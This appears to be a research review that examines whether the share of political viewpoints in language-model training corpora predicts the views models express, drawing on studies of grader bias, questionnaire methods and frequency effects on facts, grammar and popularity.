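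Text that quotes other people is harder to score. The document that Xu and colleagues reproduce for the handgun case describes Barack Obama's record on guns. It mentions his early support for a handgun ban, quotes his promise not to take away anyone's rifle, and notes that gun sales soared after his speeches. A single score for the whole document combines Obama's reported position, his quoted promise and any view of the writer's own. Scoring each sentence and recording who holds each view would keep these separate, but it would take much more work.

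The viewpoint share also excludes neutral documents, some of which are political. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic and found mostly topics such as casual conversation, programming and arithmetic, but 658 documents were about government and elections. That is only 2%, but documents with a political lean make up only about 5% of a pretraining corpus. Some of the 658 are probably left-leaning texts that the classifiers missed. Others may present both sides of a question, and a model could learn from them to do the same, which would lower its endorsement rate for both views without changing the viewpoint share.

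### Models as graders

A language model used to grade political text may itself have the political lean that these studies set out to explain. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small assistant models on 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which people had labeled as opposed. One model labeled 27.9% as opposed and the other two labeled 43.9%, and all three labeled too many tweets as neutral. Rewording the instructions helped only a little. The best result, 53.9%, came from letting a model reason before it answered. Labeling too many tweets as neutral would leave the viewpoint share unchanged if it affected both sides at the same rate, but nothing guarantees that it does.

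These figures come from models with 7 billion parameters and a single set of tweets, so they don't transfer to GPT-5.4-mini. Another result in the same study shows why checking only a grader's totals is risky. One model put the share of hate speech in a different set of tweets at 43.0%, exactly the true figure, but only because its errors cancelled out. It had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

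Party names can also bias a model used as a grader. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had models label political statements as positive, negative or neutral, and the labels changed with the party named as the source. People in an earlier version of the experiment showed this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for center-left and center-right ones. Policy articles often name parties, so the same bias could affect how a model labels them. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of the field, also warns that a model with a political slant may label texts in line with that slant.

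In the study by Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-70B graded the corpora and was also one of the eight models tested. If it scored ambiguous texts on each issue in line with its own answer on that issue, the corpus scores would partly reflect its answers, and the correlation would be too high for Llama and for any model that gives similar answers. A uniform error, such as scoring every text as slightly more liberal than it is, would barely change the correlation across the 32 cases because they would all shift by a similar amount.

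Ceron and colleagues avoided direct circularity by testing models other than the ones they used as graders. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a study of 15 political topics in the web corpus C4, had models grade the texts from the standpoint of several personas. This may dilute a single model's slant, but the grades still depend on how the model portrays each kind of reader.

### Asking the model

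Measuring a model's views seems easier than counting viewpoints in training text, because researchers can question the model as often as they like. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They used six versions of each statement (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite view) and combined these with 12 sets of instructions to make 72 prompts. They drew 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

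The reversed versions are meant to catch models that agree with anything. Such a model supports free childcare in one version and opposes it in another, but with four versions on one side and two on the other, its answers only partly cancel out. If every version counts equally, a model that always says yes scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, the same as one that supports the policy in two thirds of its answers. Averaging over many statements helps, as long as some are for a policy and others against it.

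Xu and colleagues varied the form of the answer instead. The model chose between A and B, repeated the option it preferred, or said whether it preferred one option to the other, with the options in both orders. They collected 30 answers per case. If a model's true rate is 70%, chance can move an estimate from 30 answers by about 16 percentage points either way, even if the answers are independent. With 2,160 answers the margin would be 2 points, but 30 answers to one prompt are little evidence of how the model would respond to different wording, so the real margin is wider.

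Base models are harder to score because they often continue the prompt with something that isn't an answer. Ceron and colleagues wrote the prompts as text to be continued and computed each stance score only from the items a model had answered. Pythia still gave many invalid answers, and they attribute its weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the Pile to these. Using the probabilities of the permitted answers instead would avoid invalid responses. But if "agree" and "disagree" together had only 3% of the probability, the split between them would be weak evidence of what the model normally writes.

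A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire with 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They used 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other factors. Under this design, a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would score at the center of the compass, as would a true centrist. The smallest models scored near the center, and the researchers caution against calling them moderate. The same caution applies to the weak scores of base models in the study by Ceron and colleagues.

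### Forced choice and free writing

The best-known criticism of these questionnaires is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), in which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested models of the time such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick one of the four answers. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, and even the model that gave the most valid answers did not give one for about a quarter of the propositions. Most of the invalid answers they examined set out arguments for both sides.

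The wording of the question also made a large difference. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases of the question, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

Röttger and colleagues then had two models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On roughly one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test mostly disagreed in writing. None changed in the other direction. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement, since random instability would probably have produced changes in both directions. They recommended using tests that resemble real use and limiting claims to the setting tested.

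Later work has kept the questionnaires but used them with more care. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass Test because the study needed millions of answers and earlier research had found that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) offers more direct evidence by testing seven assistant models for bias toward or against China, first with a bare choice and then after a sentence or two of reasoning. Six models leaned in the same direction both times, and the seventh stayed close to neutral. But the models still had to finish with A or B, so the test shows that the direction of bias mostly holds after brief reasoning, without showing that it predicts what a model writes freely. Debevc and colleagues, however, found that reasoning before the choice shifts a model's position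 on the compass.

The instability persists in newer models. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5, on 18 choices between pairs of values such as consistency and mercy. Switching the language from Korean to English reversed between two and six of the choices, depending on the model.

Other researchers have moved to free-text answers, which again require a grader. Grading model answers seems easier than grading web pages. For *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of realistic requests for help with writing, two annotators disagreed on only 14 of 500 responses, and the best automatic grader almost never confused support with opposition. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), though, an off-the-shelf classifier did poorly on free-text answers, and the researchers had to train one on 1,320 labeled examples. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects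 multiple-choice answers for comparability and open text because models may tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

A forced choice may be good enough for measuring a correlation across issues, as long as it usually gets the direction right. Testing for proportional inheritance is more demanding. The training objective gives us reason to expect a match in contexts like those in the corpus, and people on the web mostly argue in prose, so free writing is the fairer test. The most convincing design would use the same grader for the documents and the model's essays, so that if the grader tended to miss left-leaning texts, both shares would be affected. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues did this. Both had a language model grade the documents, but they took the tested models' views from short answers to set questions.

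## Do the views common in a corpus match those its model expresses?

Three studies have compared the stances in a corpus with those of language models, and all three report that the two tend to agree. The agreement is real, but several factors other than how common each viewpoint is in the corpus would produce it.

### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all four pretraining datasets they sampled. The smallest left-to-right ratio, 1.66 to 1, was in Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered set that OLMo 3 trains on for the last tenth of its pretraining. The table gives the ratios for the three main corpora and how strongly each corpus correlates with the base model trained on it.

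| Corpus | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Base model | Correlation over eight issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 1.77 (1.73 to 1.82) | OLMo 3 | 0.92 (0.61 to 0.99) |
| RefinedWeb | 2.27 (2.17 to 2.38) | Falcon 2 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | 2.55 (2.45 to 2.66) | Pythia | 0.66 (−0.08 to 0.93) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the ratios come from the study and are narrow because the samples are large. Those for the correlations come from the standard Fisher transformation and are wide because each correlation is based on eight points. With that few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Pythia's correlation does not, and its interval runs from slightly below 0 to nearly 1. An earlier version of the study found a correlation of 0.88 between the OLMo 2 base model and its corpus.

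In Dolma 3, 16 of the 20 most common topics among left-leaning documents are also among the 20 most common for right-leaning ones, so the skew does not arise mainly because left-leaning authors write about subjects that conservatives ignore. The exceptions include gender equality, which is only on the left-leaning list, and Christianity, which is only on the right-leaning one.

The lean varies a good deal from issue to issue. These are the shares of texts on the left-wing side, calculated from the study's document counts:

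| Left-wing side | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| For environmental protection | 79% | 77% |
| For a liberal society | 76% | 75% |
| Against liberal (free-market) economic policy | 74% | 73% |
| Against restrictive financial policy | 71% | 73% |
| For expanded social welfare | 68% | 68% |
| For an open foreign policy | 61% | 59% |
| Against "law and order" | 57% | 58% |
| Against restrictive migration policy | 54% | 54% |

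The models' stance was weakest on "law and order", which covers policing, criminal justice and surveillance. They hardly preferred either side, and the corpora lean only slightly on this issue too, which fits the frequency explanation. But the corpora are even closer to an even split on migration, where the models' stance did not stand out as weak. Classifier errors could account for the small gap between 54% and 57%, so neither issue is strong evidence for or against the frequency explanation. Pythia was the only model to lean slightly toward restricting migration, the issue on which the Pile comes closest to a tie.

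Some of the questions and texts also cover different topics. When the researchers examined open foreign policy in the earlier version, they found that the questionnaire's statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were mostly about the Middle East, the war between Russia and Ukraine, Guantanamo, American trade and similar matters. A model could match its corpus on alliances and trade and still answer a question about the EU differently.

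### A general lean can produce the same correlation

The policy names create a more serious problem. Four of the eight describe a left-wing position (such as "expanded social welfare") and four a right-wing one (such as "restrictive migration policy"). Scores run from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support), so any corpus or model that leans left on all eight policies has positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the other four.

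A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side in 60% of its answers on every issue, whatever its training text contained, would score 0.2 on the four left-wing policies and −0.2 on the four right-wing ones. Using the counts above, its scores would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile. It would match RefinedWeb slightly better than Falcon 2 does, even though its answers would not reflect which issues divide its text evenly and which do not.

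A correlation of about 0.9 over these eight scores is therefore good evidence that the corpus and model lean the same way overall, but it gives little evidence that the model leans furthest on the issues where its corpus does. A better test would first reverse the scores for the four right-wing policies, so that a positive score always meant the left-wing side. If a model then had the same lean on every issue, its scores would not vary and so could not correlate with viewpoint share. A correlation would show that viewpoint share predicts the differences between issues, as it is supposed to.

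### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues covered more issues and also compared the models with people. They took their questions from a survey of Americans' views on 32 Supreme Court rulings, which the political scientists Jessee, Malhotra and Sen published in 2022. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. In one case from the pandemic, the Court sided with a Catholic diocese against New York's limits on religious gatherings. Of those surveyed, 54% agreed with the ruling, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

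The researchers calculated the same kind of figure for eight models, five corpora and the justices. For the justices, it was the share who joined the majority. They then correlated these figures over the 32 cases. The two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, the corpus they had trained on, at 0.57 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 after preference training. Fisher's method gives confidence intervals of 0.28 to 0.77 and 0.36 to 0.80. Both intervals are clearly above zero, but squaring the correlations shows that the corpus scores account for only about a third to two fifths of the variation in the models' answers. The models' answers generally did not correlate significantly with public opinion.

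A general liberal lean explains these results less well than it explains those for the eight policies. Democrats mostly backed the rulings classed as liberal and rejected the conservative ones, so a model that always took the liberal side would correlate with them. But OLMo correlated significantly less with Democrats than with Dolma, so something more specific than a political side seems to connect its answers to the text.

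Some of the corpus scores may run in the wrong direction. In the study's sample scoring instructions, which use the handgun case, *McDonald v. Chicago*, the scorer judges whether a document supports the opinion that governments should be able to ban handguns. The Court ruled the other way. Dolma's average score for this case is 4.47 out of 5, which means strong support for the ruling if the researchers reversed the scale afterwards and strong support for handgun bans if they did not. An error in one of the 32 cases would not matter much, but several could raise or lower the correlation.

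### When is one correlation larger than another?

To say that a model resembles its corpus more than it resembles Democrats, it is not enough to compare two correlations and pick the larger. Both use the same model's answers to the same 32 questions, so they share much of their random error. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which takes this into account. Call the model 1, the corpus 2 and the Democrats 3, and write r₁₂ for the correlation between model and corpus, and so on. With n cases, the test statistic is

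t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²(1 − r₂₃)³ ) ]

where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. (The paper prints r₁₂ in place of r₂₃ in the factor 1 + r₂₃, apparently a misprint.) With 32 cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level when t is above about 2.05 or below −2.05. The term r₂₃ matters because if corpus and Democrats rank the cases almost identically, an odd answer from the model moves both correlations together, and even a small gap between them means something. If the two have little in common, the same gap could easily be chance.

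GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo passed this test. The views each model expressed correlated significantly more strongly with those in Dolma and the web corpora RedPajama and OSCAR than with those of the groups of people.

Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the public substitute for its training text, and at 0.48 with Democrats. Both correlations are significant, but the difference between them is not. If RedPajama and the Democrats correlated at 0.2, for example, t would be only about 0.27, and Llama's correlation with Democrats would have had to be about 0.11 or lower for the difference to be significant. With 32 cases, the test can detect only large differences, so Llama could still be closer to either one.

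T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. This doesn't show that T0 follows public opinion in particular, because in a Williams test the correlation was significantly stronger only than T0's correlation with the justices. The differences from its correlations with Democrats and with each corpus were not significant. Among the corpora, T0 correlated most strongly with C4, the nearest public equivalent of its training text, but this correlation was not significant.

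The views expressed by BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with those in Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR, although its training text included a version of OSCAR. The researchers suggest that its views come partly from text in other languages, where the balance of opinion may differ from that in the English text they scored. This is plausible, and it would fit the frequency explanation, because the relevant share would then be the share across all the languages. But it wouldn't explain T0, which is not multilingual and also had no significant correlation with its own corpus. Both models are older and were fine-tuned on many separate language tasks, so they may have answered these questions too erratically for any correlation to show. The results are therefore not strong evidence against an effect of frequency, but they do show that the agreement found in the other models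 doesn't occur in every model.

Xu and colleagues also caution that the cases are American disputes, which makes them a poor fit for a model trained on many languages.

### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* counted stances in C4 on 15 topics and compared them with models' answers. C4 leaned strongly progressive on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. The study concludes, partly from fine-tuning experiments, that bias in web text can carry over into a model's output.

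OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a consulting firm's summary of the study, gives figures for the individual models. It reports a correlation with C4 of 0.56 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is significant, and 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, which is not. The p-values, 0.030 and 0.137, are consistent with these correlations across 15 topics. The confidence intervals are again wide, at 0.07 to 0.83 for Llama and −0.14 to 0.76 for Gemma.

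The summary also reports that Llama's stance had the same direction as C4's on 87% of topics, and Gemma's did on 80%. C4 was supportive on 80% of the topics, so a model that was supportive on every topic would match C4 about as often as Gemma did.

The economic results also conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that about three quarters of the texts with a position on free-market policy opposed it. The conflict is more likely to come from the methods than from the corpora, because the corpora they compared are very similar. Ceron and colleagues counted stances only in documents already flagged as left- or right-leaning, whereas the C4 study selected documents by topic. If the measured lean of web text on economics depends on how researchers sample it, then whether that lean matches a model's views also depends on the sampling.

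### Similar corpora

If a model's views come from its training text, they should match its own corpus better than other corpora. The evidence is a weak test of this because the corpora are so similar. Over the eight policy issues, correlations between the four datasets range from 0.93 to 0.997, and RefinedWeb and the Pile differ by at most 3 percentage points on any issue.

When two corpora are this similar, a model that correlates with one is bound to correlate with the other. If a is the correlation between a model and its corpus, and b the correlation between that corpus and a second one, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

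ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

The views OLMo 3 expresses correlate at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3, which correlate at 0.953 with those in the Pile. OLMo 3's correlation with the Pile is therefore at least 0.76, which is significant over eight issues. OLMo 3 did not train on the Pile, but someone who knew only that correlation could wrongly conclude that it had.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem. Every model they tested except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whatever it had trained on. This includes GPT-4o, whose training text is undisclosed. That text may well contain many of the same web pages, in which case the correlation would reflect GPT-4o's training, but the study can't establish this. The same doubt applies to models whose corpora are known. The researchers attribute the pattern to the similar leanings of the three corpora and of the models'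 training text. C4 and the Pile were less like the other three corpora in the study's data, possibly because their makers selected documents differently.

Ceron and colleagues chose their three model families partly to answer this objection. The families share no training datasets, which supports the researchers' argument that the skew they found is not an artifact of one dataset that everybody uses. They also suggest, reasonably, that models from different developers may have such similar politics because their corpora are similar. However, separately named datasets can still contain copies of the same web pages. And three models that match three nearly identical sets of scores provide little more evidence than one model would, because none was trained on text with a different balance of views.

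The corpora do differ on a few issues. RefinedWeb and the Pile both differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 in the strength of their political leaning on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy. None of these differences is significant for law and order or restrictive financial policy. If viewpoint share matters, Falcon 2 and Pythia should differ from OLMo 3 on the first two issues, in the same direction as their corpora, but not on the last two. This comparison would be more informative than another high correlation across all eight issues. A cruder test uses the overall ratios. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, so Pythia should be the most left-leaning base model, but its many invalid answers make it a bad candidate for this test.

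### A shared cause

A corpus and its model may also agree because something else, such as public opinion, influences both. The people who write web pages are also the people whose preferences developers try to satisfy. The Supreme Court study is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because OLMo matched Dolma much better than it matched any surveyed group. But the people who write most of the political text online and those who write and rate example answers for chatbots may resemble each other more than either group resembles a national sample, in which case their shared views could still influence both corpus and model.

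Post-training is the most likely source of such an influence on assistants, and every model in the Supreme Court study had been post-trained. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training text, but that text contained relevant documents for at most 15 of the 32 cases.

Base models allow a cleaner inference because they have learned only from their corpus, so any opinions they have must come from there. But those opinions may not come from the share of texts on each side of an issue. A model might support environmental protection because 79% of the texts with a position support it, because scientific papers on the climate lead to that conclusion, or because a question in formal prose makes it continue in the style of left-leaning newspapers. All three are effects of the training text and could produce the same correlation, but only the first is an effect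 of how common the view is in texts on that issue.

The measurement is the weak point of this inference. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites earlier work that found surveys unsuitable for base models, and describes biases from pretraining as much more deeply hidden than those from instruction tuning. Ceron and colleagues did find significant correlations for two base models using such a survey, which suggests that the method can detect something. But the base models often gave contradictory answers to the same statement, so their stances were weak.

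That weakness doesn't affect the correlations. If a base model's scores were exactly a tenth of RefinedWeb's, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would support environmental protection in only 53% of the answers that took a side, compared with 79% of the texts. Ceron and colleagues caution that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model's behavior proportionally.

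## What do frequency effects on facts and reasoning imply for opinions?

The comparisons between corpora and models covered 8, 15 or 32 issues, too few to show how the endorsement rate changes as a view becomes more common. Studies of factual knowledge use thousands of questions, and some change the training text instead of only counting what it contains, so they show more clearly how frequency affects a model's answers. But they measure whether those answers are correct, and most political opinions can't be marked right or wrong.

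### Facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two large question sets and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered correctly 25% of the time when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% of the time when there were about 10,000.

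The count is a crude measure. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But simpler counts did worse. Among questions with fewer than five matching documents, the number of documents that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone, no longer correlated with accuracy. A model seems to need text that connects the two, however much text it has seen on the general topic.

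People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts aren't simply harder. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every matching document from C4 (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model was much less accurate than one trained on all of C4 on questions that had lost many documents, but about as accurate on questions that had lost few, which both models mostly got wrong.

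### The log-linear relation

A straight line through the two BLOOM figures, with the number of documents n on a logarithmic scale, is

accuracy = 25% + 10 points × log₁₀(n / 10)

Each tenfold increase in n, the number of documents, adds 10 percentage points to accuracy, which is 25% at 10 documents, 35% at 100, 45% at 1,000 and 55% at 10,000. The first 10-point gain requires 90 extra documents, and the last requires 9,000. The model is only 1.2 times as likely to get a fact right with 10,000 documents as with 1,000. Making the whole corpus five times larger would add 7 points, which fits the researchers' view that moderately larger datasets bring small gains.

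If endorsement followed the same line as facts, a view with ten times as much text as its rival would be far less than ten times as likely to be the model's answer. Under proportional inheritance, it would be ten times as likely, with the model supporting the view in 91% of its answers and opposing it in 9%. Whether the line for facts carries over to opinions therefore makes a large difference to the predicted answers.

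The line is also an average over many questions. Kandpal and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each answer was either right or wrong. Perhaps the model needs a minimum amount of text to learn each fact, and that minimum varies from fact to fact. Average accuracy would then rise smoothly even if each answer switched abruptly from wrong to right. A smooth curve for facts is therefore weak evidence that the endorsement rate for one opinion rises smoothly with its frequency.

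### Arithmetic and word association

Frequency also affects tasks that seem to require reasoning more than recall. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers with that on the least common tenth.

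| Task | Examples in prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 36% | 78 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88% | 17 points |
| Years to months | 8 | 45% | 55 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

For the two conversions, the researchers counted how often the number appeared near the unit of time. The gap disappeared on the one task that the model had mastered, where accuracy was too high to leave room for a gap. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data. Small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply, which probably explains part of the gap, but accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Influence-function studies, which estimate how individual documents affect an answer, can help answer whether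 reasoning depends on the same kind of text as recall.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects without retraining. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word. Barack Obama appears most often with Chicago in the models' training text, so a model that relied on word association might give Chicago as his birthplace. For each subject, the researchers compared the two words that appear with it most often, holding other measured factors as constant as they could. They included sentences for which the association gives the wrong answer.

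Appearing most often with the subject of a fact made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's answer. The effect was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves. It also varied by type of fact. Across 25 retrained versions of BERT, it averaged almost zero for people's occupations and 58 points for the manufacturers of products. Models with random parameters showed no effect. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the text and the answer, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption.

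### What later work has changed

More text about a subject brings more correct answers, but also more errors that come from an association with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least-read subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 1% were errors of this kind. For the most-read subjects, 52% were correct and 14% were errors of this kind. The remaining answers were errors without such an association. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that even for the most popular subjects, GPT-4, an older commercial model, answered only 48% of general questions correctly.

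Newer experiments also show when in training a model relies on frequency. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in the corpus, but Brazil is larger. At each stage of training, they tested whether frequency, order in the prompt or actual size best predicted the model's choice. They used 18 kinds of question, half asking for the larger item and half for the smaller (or the equivalent, such as the earlier birth year).

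Early in the training of OLMo-2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers on 15 of the 18 questions. These included eight of the nine questions that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. Later, the model tended to pick whichever name came first or last in the prompt, and on some questions it eventually learned to choose by size. On the areas of countries, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position.

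Chan and colleagues also trained small models on text in which every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for common names was much weaker in these models, which is good evidence that the uneven frequencies had caused it. However, evening out the frequencies meant choosing different documents, so the topics changed too. The small models trained on ordinary text were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more common name.

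*Pythia* found that the gap in accuracy between common and rare terms widened during training and appeared mainly in larger models. This may seem to conflict with the previous result, but both can be true, because a model can keep learning more about common things than rare ones while becoming less likely to choose a common name just because it is common. The tendency to choose what is common matters more for opinions, because endorsing a view means choosing it over a rival.

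### Relative share and total count

Experiments in which two answers compete are closer to political disputes than trivia questions are. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial sequences that were identical except for one part, which determined the correct ending. One ending was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Models sometimes gave the common ending when the rare one was correct, and the rate of this error rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio.

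This relation is also log-linear, but in relative frequency. It also describes a failure to use context, because the prompt always contained enough information to give the right ending. The political equivalent would be a model that is asked for a small faction's position and gives the party's instead. Such cases are common in politics, but the experiment used random tokens, so the slope probably doesn't transfer.

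The best evidence that relative share matters more than total count comes from grammar. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" and avoid "She donated the library the books", although "She gave the library the books" is fine. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked whether models avoid the odd form because the verb's usual form appears in its place, or simply because they have seen the verb so often in other forms. For each verb, they measured the usual form's share of the two competing forms, which is a direct counterpart of viewpoint share, and the verb's total frequency. They took the counts from Dolma for OLMo and used the Pile as a proxy for the other models' training data.

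They then measured how much less probability each model assigned to the odd form than to the usual one. The strength of this preference correlated at 0.72 with the usual form's share when total frequency was held constant, but at only 0.24 with total frequency when share was held constant. The same contrast appeared when they compared the corpus counts with people's judgments of the sentences instead of the models' preferences (0.58 against 0.12).

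Guo and colleagues also changed the frequencies in a small experiment that fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on sentences containing ten verbs. Tripling the frequency of the usual form strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling the frequency of the odd form weakened that preference by only 0.29. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that established forms suppress competing forms. They acknowledge, however, that the original training text already favored the usual forms, so the second change had to counteract a much larger body of text. If opinions behave similarly, adding minority-view text might shift a trained model less than adding the same amount of majority-view text.

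### Popularity

A model's popularity judgments also track how often things are mentioned in its training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. They repeatedly asked two OLMo assistant models which of two names was more popular, and built a ranking from each model's answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions, compared with 0.755 for Wikipedia page views and 0.737 for the 7-billion-parameter model's ranking.

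The study concludes that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia. The figures don't establish this, because they correlate both the judgments and Wikipedia page views with the number of mentions, but not with each other. By the bound used earlier for similar corpora, the larger model's correlation with page views could be anywhere from about 0.20 to nearly 1. Drawing the names from the two extremes of the frequency range also raised the correlations. The larger model's correlation with mentions was 0.51 among the 1,000 most-mentioned names alone and 0.31 among the 1,000 least-mentioned. In both groups it was higher than the correlation between page views and mentions, most clearly among the rare names, where the latter was only 0.10.

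Asking a model what is popular is close to asking it what is frequent, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. A better test is whether a model favors popular answers when the question is about something else. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and varied the fame of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. In one version, all three wrong answers were more famous than the right one. Across 22 models on one question set, the average correlation in that version between being correct and the fame of the chosen answer was −0.86.

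Accuracy is more informative than that figure, since every wrong choice in this version is automatically a more famous one. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% against randomly chosen wrong answers and 45.5% against famous ones. Gemma-2-9B improved from 29.3% to 33.6%, perhaps because a famous name that doesn't fit the question is easy to rule out. Some commercial models got worse, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Famous wrong answers seem to mislead some models moderately and others hardly at all, a weaker effect than the study's headline correlation suggests.

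### Applying this to opinions

The line for facts can't describe two opposing views at once. The table shows the line applied to a dispute in which the total amount of text grows but texts in favor always outnumber texts against by ten to one.

| Texts in favor | Texts against | Line: support | Line: opposition | Line: total | Proportional: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 45% | 35% | 80% | 91% |
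| 10,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 45% | 100% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 65% | 55% | 120% | 91% |

Knowledge of two facts can grow together, so both lines can rise. Support for a proposal and opposition to it, however, are shares of the same answers. In the first row, the remaining 20% of answers could be neutral, but the last row adds up to more than 100%, which is impossible. Endorsement must therefore depend at least partly on how much text each side has relative to the other, as the preferences did in the grammar study. It could still rise with the logarithm of the ratio between the two amounts, but we can't work out how steeply from the studies of facts.

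Total count probably matters for obscure positions. A model trained on only a dozen texts by a small religious movement may be unable to state the movement's position on inheritance tax, just as it may fail to reproduce a fact that appears in a dozen documents. Positions in mainstream disputes appear far more often. About 0.5% of the RefinedWeb sample took a side on restrictive financial policy, which would be about 500,000 texts in a corpus of 100 million documents. At that scale, a model has almost certainly learned that both positions exist, and the open question is which one it expresses.

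A model can also know a view well without endorsing it. For example, it can learn the theory that the Moon landings were faked from articles that debunk it, and then explain the theory in detail. Counts of names and word pairs don't distinguish texts that support a view from texts that reject it, so the word associations Elazar and colleagues measured could make a model more familiar with a proposal whichever side the texts take. Viewpoint share does distinguish them, but the evidence on facts and popularity mostly concerns exposure.

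Another difference between facts and opinions could make frequency matter more for opinions. In the comparison of countries, the larger models eventually stopped preferring the more common name because knowing the countries' sizes predicted the text better. Whether the state should spend less has no correct answer that could replace frequency in this way, though other regularities in the text could, including the position of the options in a questionnaire. The closest factual parallel is training on contradictory answers to the same problem, where consistency can compete with frequency.

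Frequency effects don't clearly disappear in larger models. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models learned to compare countries by size, which smaller ones failed to do. But OLMo's popularity judgments matched its corpus more closely in the larger model, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models more often replaced a rare answer with a common one. Larger models may rely on more specific frequencies, such as how common a view is among economists, which would fit the earlier finding that overall word frequencies generally affect their predictions less.

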